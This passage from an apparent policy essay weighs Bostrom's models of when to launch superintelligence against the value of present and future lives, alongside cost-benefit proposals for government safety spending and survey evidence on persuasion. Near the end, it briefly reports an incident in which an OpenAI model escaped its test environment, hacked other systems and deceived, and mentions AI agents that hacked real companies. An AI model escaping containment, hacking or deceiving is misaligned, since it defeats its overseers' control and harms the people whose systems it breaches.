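| 5% | 0.65 pp | 2.30 pp |
| 20% | 0.53 pp | 1.93 pp |
| 50% | 0.31 pp | 1.18 pp |

A constant risk of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan but puts the deaths at the wrong times. It implies that 205 million people die each year, more than three times the real number, and that a child is as likely to die next year as a 90-year-old. People mostly die when they are old, and much of the world's population is young. For a delay of a year or two, an annual risk of 0.76% is the better figure. It becomes too low for longer delays, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

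The choice of death rate matters for risks in the range that many researchers report. Suppose safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. At Bostrom's death rate, waiting is then worthwhile only if the risk is above about 19%, but at the real death rate the threshold is about 6%.

A short delay can lose as many lives as the large sums in earlier examples could save. A donor could prevent about 1.8 million deaths by spending $10 billion on mosquito nets. At 170,000 deaths a day, an 11-day delay would lose about as many lives. A $10 billion safety programme and an 11-day delay therefore both break even at a risk reduction of about 0.02 pp. The prospect of life extension barely changes the donor's break-even figure, because a child saved by the nets would also have a chance of living for 1,400 years.

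### The best length of delay

It is worth waiting as long as each further year lowers the risk by more than the break-even amount. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table assumes that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The second row applies his formula to the real death rate, and the other rows are his own results.

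| Assumptions | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| No discounting, real death rate | No delay | 11 years | 20 years | 24 years |
| 3% discount rate | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

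The second row overstates the longer delays because it doesn't account for ageing among the people waiting. If 1% of them died each year, the best delay would be about 9 years at a 20% starting risk and 17 years at 50%.

The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. It can also be short when research is very slow, because waiting barely lowers the risk. At a 50% starting risk with no discounting, Bostrom finds that people should wait about four years if research removes half of the remaining risk each year, and not at all if it removes only 1%.

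Discounting usually favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would bring. But if life after the launch would be much better, an impatient person also wants it to start sooner. If life becomes twice as good, the best delay at a 50% starting risk falls from 7.7 years at a 1.5% discount rate to 5.7 years at a 5% rate.

The risk remaining at the best launch date can be very large. Under the assumptions in the last row, people who start with a 50% risk should launch when it has fallen to about 21%.

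### Fast development and a short pause

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Bostrom expects it to speed up when AI capable of becoming superintelligent first exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, so progress later slows.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. A 20% risk would fall to about 14% after 3.6 months and 10.5% after 1.3 years. Another year would remove only about 0.5 pp, which is less than the break-even of 0.6 pp at the real death rate and far less than the break-even at the death rate Bostrom uses. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years at either death rate.

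Bostrom also considers the case where people can choose how quickly to reach that point. If such AI is ten years away and launching it today would carry a 20% risk, his model favours developing it as fast as possible and then pausing for 1.3 years.

The case for hurrying is weaker than the case for pausing. At a starting risk of 50%, each extra year of research before the system exists would lower the risk at launch by about 1.3 percentage points, if research removes 5% of the risk a year. Without discounting, the break-even at the real death rate is 0.5 points, so rushing would lose more life-years than it saved. The best pause would also be 6.3 years instead of 1.3. At a starting risk of 20%, an extra year of early research would lower the risk by about 0.5 points, slightly below the break-even.

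A fixed pause also prevents developers from adjusting the launch date as they learn more about the risk. In another version of the model, nobody knows the true risk at the start, and developers test the system each time research removes a further fifth of it. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. Developers launch sooner after a run of passes and later after repeated failures. Depending on the scenario, testing shortens the average wait by up to two years or lengthens it by about as much, and people are better off with the tests in every scenario.

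Bostrom warns that a real pause could go wrong in many ways. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He prefers a pause by the leading developer alone, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, much shorter than most of the optimal pauses in his models.

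### If future generations count

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom reached a very different conclusion for people who hold the total view. Galaxies last for billions of years, so humanity would lose a tiny fraction of what it could achieve if it were delayed by a few years or decades, but all of it if it went extinct. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

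At that rate, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by one in a billion, which is over seven million times less than the 0.76 pp needed when only people alive today count. Suppose a one-year delay would lower the risk by 0.1 pp. The delay would lose about seven times as many lives as it saved if only present people count, but the same reduction in risk would justify waiting a million years if future generations count too. Bostrom's two papers are compatible, because the earlier one says that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed.

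The 10-million-year figure excludes the risk that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic destroys humanity during the delay, when superintelligence might have prevented it. Ord's estimates imply about a 7% existential risk this century from causes other than AI, or nearly 0.08% a year. If safe superintelligence would eliminate those other risks, a year's delay must cut the AI risk by almost 0.08 percentage points to leave humanity's chances unchanged. That is still only about a tenth of the present-person figure, but no longer negligible.

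The gap also narrows if the future is short. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction whatever happens with AI, surviving this century gives us about 500 more years on average. A year's delay could then lose up to 1/500 of the future's value, and the break-even could be as high as 0.2 percentage points.

### Growth and extinction in Jones's model

Economists have asked a similar question about income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper whose journal version is *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), considers how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the first of its two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly extinction risk of δ. People should keep using it as long as

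δ × v < 10%,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for an average American today, based on a value of $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of $40,000. It rises as people get richer and another dollar matters less to them.

If δ is 2%, the left side is already 12%, and people should never switch the AI on. If δ is 1%, they should use it until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and they would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If consumption loses value faster, at the rate Jones uses in his later spending model, they should stop after 4.5 years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction.

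In the second model, extinction is a single risk at the moment people adopt AI, and AI can lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The first column is the rate at which extra consumption loses value, where 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility.

| Rate | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
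|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much welfare consumption can provide. Longer lives have no such limit in the model. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This lowers the model's total discount rate from 2% to 1.5% a year, which raises the value of the future from 50 years of present welfare (1/0.02) to about 67 (1/0.015). A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so the break-even risk is 25%, before adding any benefit from higher incomes.

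Placing more weight on the future can make the planner even more willing to gamble if AI lengthens lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, the tolerable risk with infinite consumption in the middle row falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect lifespans, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. In the second case, longer lives benefit every later generation and, because birth rates stay the same, make the population grow faster forever.

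This is consistent with the 10-million-year result because the choice is different. Jones's planner has to adopt AI now or give up longer lives permanently. A planner who could wait until AI was safer would lose only the years of delay. Jones says it may be best to wait until people can't lower the risk any further, and that his cut-offs would apply then. He adds that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people consider the chance of extinction worse. People with that view would have lower cut-offs.

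Houlden's "The AI Dilemma" (2024) extends the first model with 2% yearly growth without AI and the option of a pause. Ordinary growth makes AI less necessary, and in one case the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause that lowers AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% reduces welfare in most cases, by about 0.4% at worst, because it postpones the growth from AI. In the best case it raises the value of the future by 3.3%. Houlden later found an error in the code behind the results for longer pauses. With the error corrected, pausing is best in some further cases.

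### Doubts about life extension

The case for speed that counts only people alive today depends on a medical breakthrough that nobody has demonstrated. Suppose a successful launch has some chance of extending lives to 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves people with the 40 years they already had. The next table uses the real death rate and ignores the small corrections for failed launches and the extra year.

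| Chance of life extension | Highest risk for launching now over never | Break-even for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 0.76 pp |
| 10% | 77% | 0.6 pp |
| 1% | 25% | 0.2 pp |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.03 pp |

The break-even probability falls slowly at first as doubt about life extension grows, because that doubt reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe as well as from a delay. Only someone who thinks the breakthrough very unlikely would expect to lose little from a year's delay. In the lower rows, most of the value comes from a small chance of an enormous benefit, as it does when counting the distant future, and people who distrust such reasoning will give that value less weight.

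Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, which would make waiting safer. Bostrom models a case where death rates fall suddenly before the launch, to the level he expects after it. With a 50% starting risk and a 3% discount rate, the best pause in the scenario above then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a 1.5% discount rate, it is about 15 years. Critics objected that he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer delays, but said it has been slow so far.

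### What people alive today want

The model counts how long and how well people live, but people also care about what happens to others. An old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

That reply leaves out people's wish for humanity to survive. Many people would be horrified to learn that they will have no distant descendants, even though they would never meet them. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis replaces people's actual preferences with a concern for their own wellbeing. He thinks an average person would be baffled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse.

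Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences but thinks they belong in a separate analysis that considers more than the interests of existing people. He regards the person-affecting view as only one of several considerations that a sensible moral view should take into account. He also argues that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

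Even modest concern for future generations changes the result a great deal. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then on Bostrom's assumptions purely self-interested people should launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 32%, and can expect 774 years of life. If they accept 10% less, or about 696 years, they can wait almost 22 years, and the risk falls to 16%.

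### Who gains from speed and who decides

The best launch date also varies between people, because they differ in their chance of dying during a year's delay. Someone with a 5% chance of dying in the next year benefits from the delay only if it lowers the AI risk by almost 5 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07%, should welcome a year's delay for almost any reduction in that risk.

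Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. One could object that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so the young have the stronger claim and the launch should come later. He thinks this objection confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it now. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

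This leaves open who may take the risk on everyone's behalf. Haggstrom argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom expects that processes without full legitimacy will decide the outcome, and is more interested in how people might influence those processes. Requiring consent could also change the timing. Because old people account for so many deaths, most people's chance of dying next year is well below the 0.76% average. If everyone voted purely to extend their own life, the majority would probably choose a longer delay than the one that maximises average life expectancy.

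## What concern for future generations adds to government policy

Public consent limits how much a democracy can spend on safety, as well as how fast it can develop AI. Shulman and Thornley therefore propose that governments fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a standard cost-benefit test, and do more for future generations only as far as citizens are willing to pay for it. They argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this, because the cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one designed around future generations. That is plausible for ordinary spending, but much less so if the best remaining way to make AI safe is to delay it for many years.

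### The overshoot argument

Longtermists argue that governments should do more about catastrophic risk because of the value of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Suppose a government values a year of life at $100,000 and counts the 10¹⁸ life-years in Bostrom's conservative case. Lowering extinction risk by one in a billion is then worth $100 trillion, more than three years of US output. They warn longtermists against applying official dollar values to future lives in this way, and cite Matheny's paper on human extinction as an example of the practice.

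They also write that a government that followed the argument might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that add even slightly to the risk. It could build colonies deep underground, permanently cut off from the rest of the world, and train the residents to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and the arts.

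Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis has a better chance because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, and US agencies already use the method. But somebody still has to campaign for it, and each campaigner gives up a lot for a tiny share of a benefit that almost everyone would receive. Shulman and Thornley hope longtermists will take on this work.

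Even modest policies may be hard to pass. Twenty-four US-based experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure in early 2025 for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They doubted that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical over the study's three rounds.

### How much risk reduction a cost-benefit policy would miss

Shulman and Thornley argue that spending more than cost-benefit analysis justifies would achieve little. One reason is that the best measures for protecting the long-term future, such as AI safety research and monitoring for new pathogens, also save present lives cheaply enough to pass a cost-benefit test. The extra spending could fund only less effective measures.

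The other is that measures overlap, so each reduces the benefit of the others. In their example, safer biomedical research and a monitoring network would each halve a 1% existential risk from engineered pathogens. Either alone would remove 0.5 percentage points, but once the network exists, safer research would remove only another 0.25 percentage points.

These numbers are illustrative and come from biology. The rates of diminishing returns considered earlier allow a rough test for AI. Suppose the risk is 5%, the world has already spent $3 billion on safety, and each doubling of the total removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. Suppose also that the US government keeps spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety by Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation. The table compares the result with spending ten times as much.

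| Remaining risk removed by each doubling | Spending that passes the test | Risk left | Risk left at ten times the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.8 trillion | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 5% | $1.5 trillion | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 0.7% | $0.3 trillion | 4.8% | 4.7% |

The cost-benefit policy achieves 85% of the larger budget's risk reduction in the top row, 79% in the middle row and 68% in the bottom row. In the middle row, the first $1.5 trillion reduces risk by 1.8 percentage points, and the next $13.6 trillion reduces it by only another 0.5. AI safety research probably could not absorb such sums, but the pattern supports Shulman and Thornley's argument.

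Whether 0.5 pp is a small loss depends on whose lives we count. It equals the risk reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from their $400 billion package on their preferred estimate. In Bostrom's conservative case, it is worth 50 trillion future lives, so a longtermist would consider it an enormous loss, but voters might never agree to prevent it.

The two policies would also divide a fixed budget differently. A longtermist government would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war, which humanity would probably survive, to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

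Ord, commenting on a draft of the chapter, doubted that the cost-benefit policy would fund as much as Shulman and Thornley suggest. Britain has a fifth of the American population and a lower official value of life, about £2 million, so he estimated that the same package would miss the threshold there by a factor of about 25. If American lives are valued at the cautious figure of $7 million, the benefits to Britain would be smaller than those to America by a factor closer to 13. If Britain paid alone, the break-even risk reduction for $10 billion of AI spending would then be about 0.02 percentage points.

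Thornley replied that smaller countries could share the cost. Ord thought such agreements were notoriously hard to reach. Thornley offered the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a counterexample. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the treaty succeeded partly because the United States would have gained even by acting alone.

### Long pauses

Measures other than spending may reduce the risk from AI most. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by how much political will they need. The most demanding relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. With less political will, the US government might secure one to three years, or a leading company might use a lead of two to nine months for this work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*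 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances until developers can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep using today's safe applications.

Measures like these may need little public money, but they could deprive people alive today of the benefits of advanced AI. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 5% risk, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and a successful launch would let people live for centuries. By the earlier calculations, launching without any delay is best if only people alive today count.

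If all future generations count, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that another disaster happens first, which is almost 0.08% a year based on Ord's estimates. The best delay is then about 18 years, which lowers the AI risk from 5% to about 0.75%. A policy that counts only present people would achieve none of that reduction.

The gap is narrower under other assumptions. At a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is about 11 years for present people alone and 31 years when future generations count, and the shorter delay achieves roughly 70% of the risk reduction. If superintelligence has only a 1% chance of extending lives that much, the best delay for present people facing a 5% risk is about nine years, ignoring any lost economic growth. Shulman and Thornley's claim that returns diminish steeply may therefore hold for spending but not for delay.

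Their claim about democratic limits would still apply to a long halt. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, found that a majority favored measures for deploying AI safely over either an outright ban or no oversight.

### Refuges and altruistic willingness to pay

Some measures would do almost nothing for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley call these pure longtermist goods. Their main example is refuges, which are well-equipped shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation.

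Suppose a refuge would save 10,000 Americans who would otherwise die in any global catastrophe. At $7 million per life, that is worth $70 billion. With the 1.85% risk per decade that Shulman and Thornley use, the expected benefit is about $1.3 billion, or $660 million after discounting for ten years at 7%. A refuge that cost more than that would fail a standard cost-benefit analysis. A longtermist would still value it for the generations that might descend from the survivors, although it would be little use against a hostile AI system that could find it. Preventing a comfortable form of disempowerment in which nobody dies would also mainly benefit later generations.

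Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund such goods on the basis of citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, which is what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments rather than to benefit themselves. They take the idea from *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein (2017). Posner and Sunstein argue that someone who cares about dolphins is worse off when dolphins suffer, and that the best available measure of this loss is what that person would pay to protect them. They apply the same reasoning to concern for future generations, and argue that an agency that ignores such losses may be acting arbitrarily, and therefore unlawfully.

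American regulators and courts have already accepted versions of this reasoning:

- The Department of Justice argued that its rules on wheelchair access would be worth their cost if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay just pennies each, on average, for better access.
- For a rule against prison rape, regulators used a survey in which Americans outside prison were willing to pay over $300,000 to prevent one case.
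- In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court struck down a method of assessing environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

If 330 million Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think that would be enough to build extensive refuges and achieve most of what a much larger budget could.

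The same $5 would strengthen the case for AI safety spending only modestly. If Americans would pay it every year for ten years to lower extinction risk by 0.01 pp, purely for the sake of future generations, that would add $16.5 billion to the roughly $65 billion that such a cut is worth at Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices. The break-even risk reduction for $10 billion of AI safety spending would fall from 0.0015 pp to about 0.0012 pp. Counting future people directly would lower it by a factor of millions. The effect of willingness to pay is much smaller because it measures how much present people care about future generations, not how much those generations stand to lose.

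One objection to counting people's concern for others in government policy is that people also care what those others have to pay. Counting only the benefits to others would then lead everyone to pay more than they want. Shulman and Thornley accept this in general but reply that future generations won't be paying for refuges built today. Another objection is that people could act on their moral commitments through charities instead. But many people would contribute only if others did too, which a government can ensure through taxes.

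Measuring willingness to pay is harder to defend. Posner and Sunstein acknowledge that economists dispute whether surveys can measure it reliably, and answers about extinction vary enormously. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans what share of the world's income should go towards reducing extinction risk. The median answer was 11%. Applied to American GDP, that would be about $9,500 per person per year, nearly 2,000 times Shulman and Thornley's $5, so most respondents were probably not thinking of their own taxes.

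### How people judge extinction

Shulman and Thornley hope that longtermists can raise citizens' willingness to pay by making their case in public. Their evidence comes from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which tested Parfit's comparison on members of the public. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the greater loss was between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who chose the latter regarded extinction as uniquely bad.

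| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

When judging human extinction, most people seem to focus on the immediate deaths. Schubert and colleagues found that more people regarded extinction as uniquely bad when the victims were zebras rather than humans. A short reminder that humanity could otherwise have a long future roughly doubled the share who saw human extinction that way. The study doesn't show how long this effect lasts, or whether anyone who changed their answer would pay higher taxes. The idea behind the total view, that a new happy person makes the world better, also had limited appeal. The average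 answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above neutral.

### The case for a commitment

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept the cost-benefit limit permanently, in private as well as in public. In their view, longtermists may try to persuade citizens to pay more for future generations, but should not urge governments to go beyond what citizens are willing to pay, even after governments have funded everything that passes the cost-benefit test.

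Part of the reason is respect for other people's preferences, and the rest is strategic. Longtermists and everyone else could both gain from better protection against catastrophes, but people may fear that longtermists in power would impose heavy burdens for the sake of distant generations. If that fear keeps longtermists out of politics, both sides miss out on those gains. A credible commitment to the limit would remove the reason for the fear and save both sides the money they would spend lobbying against each other. Longtermists could make the commitment credible by defending the limit now and helping to write it into executive orders and law.

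The more risk reduction the cost-benefit policy misses, the more longtermists give up by making this commitment. If the policy achieves 80% of the possible reduction, a longtermist might reasonably accept the shortfall in return for wide support. But if only a long pause would greatly reduce the risk, and the pause would make present people worse off, the commitment could leave extinction risk several percentage points higher. Longtermists would then have to persuade the public to accept the pause for the sake of later generations.

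### Ord's objections

Ord was sympathetic to the argument that concern for present people is enough to justify substantial government spending, but he didn't think it quite succeeded. He also disputed that longtermist reasoning must demand too much of people today. Many moral views treat it as especially bad for one generation to end humanity. Someone might feel, for example, that 10,000 generations have handed down a partnership that their own generation has no right to break. Even someone who thinks people matter equally whenever they live can accept limits on what a government may force people to sacrifice. Similarly, most people who believe that foreigners matter equally don't conclude that their government should give away nearly all its money.

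Ord's own recommendations are modest. In *The Precipice*, he proposes raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, until it exceeds spending on ice cream, with 1% of world output as a possible longer-term target. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of US GDP, so Ord's longer-term target is about eight times larger as a share of output.

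Thornley replied that the overshoot objection applies only to the best-known longtermist argument, which adds up the value of all the happy lives that extinction would prevent. He accepted that other arguments avoid the problem but said they offer too little guidance. A government can't use them to work out how much a measure must reduce the risk for each $1 billion it costs. For instance, a duty to past generations is a reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't imply any particular break-even reduction.

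Ord also thought the phrase "democratically unacceptable" confused what is politically impossible with what is wrong. Leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees with them, and people admire leaders who did so to end slavery. Thornley answered that arguing on behalf of future people is not undemocratic, but that a government would be wrong to impose costs far beyond what its citizens are willing to pay. Ord pointed out that governments often waste small sums on safety without being undemocratic, for example by spending $10 million to save a tenth of a life on average. Thornley agreed that a policy becomes unacceptable only when its cost exceeds what citizens are willing to pay by a large amount as well as a large factor.

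Ord's last, practical objection was that cost-benefit analysis may persuade civil servants choosing between routine measures, but it bores many voters and politicians and repels others. Appeals to future generations, he said, can inspire them. Thornley conceded most of this. He and Shulman propose using cost-benefit analysis to decide which measures to fund, and campaigners can use longtermist arguments to win support for the measures that pass.

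### Which arguments persuade voters and legislators

Coleman and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that Ord is right that cost-benefit reasoning has weak appeal. They gave American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of an event by its consequences, and told them to apply the method to extinction. The training didn't change how highly participants prioritised extinction compared with healthcare, education and other issues, but it reduced their median estimate of the probability of extinction this century from 12% to 5%.

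Appeals to the future have some basis in what people already believe. Participants gave the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die among their most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking extinction would be bad. But when another group ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, below law and order but above transport.

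Messages about extinction from AI have also done poorly when tested directly against messages about other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. The method measures only relative appeal, so people may have found the extinction messages persuasive but the others more so. The test took place in October 2025, before several widely reported incidents of AI misbehaviour.

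One of those incidents seems to have made catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people rated a message continuously as they heard it. In July, liberals found warnings from the heads of AI companies fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Both liberals and conservatives then took future dangers more seriously. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

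Participants supported specific safeguards, such as government testing and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They also doubted promises that AI would greatly improve health and longevity. Voters who share those doubts would expect to lose less from a delay than Bostrom's calculations imply.

Politicians may respond better to warnings about extinction than the message tests suggest. García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the British parliamentarians she briefed publicly backed a campaign statement that recognised AI as an extinction risk. She found it more effective to show them the scientists and company heads who had signed a similar warning than to assert the danger herself. She also used opinion polls and comparisons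 with the safety rules for bridges, medicines and aircraft. But the parliamentarians had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more receptive than their colleagues, and no comparison group heard a different argument.

Some of this support has led to proposed legislation. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 11 British MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three US state AI safety laws appealed mainly to present danger. They cited AI agents that had hacked real companies, and warned that digital infrastructure and other essential systems were at risk. One sponsor published the statement under the headline *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*.
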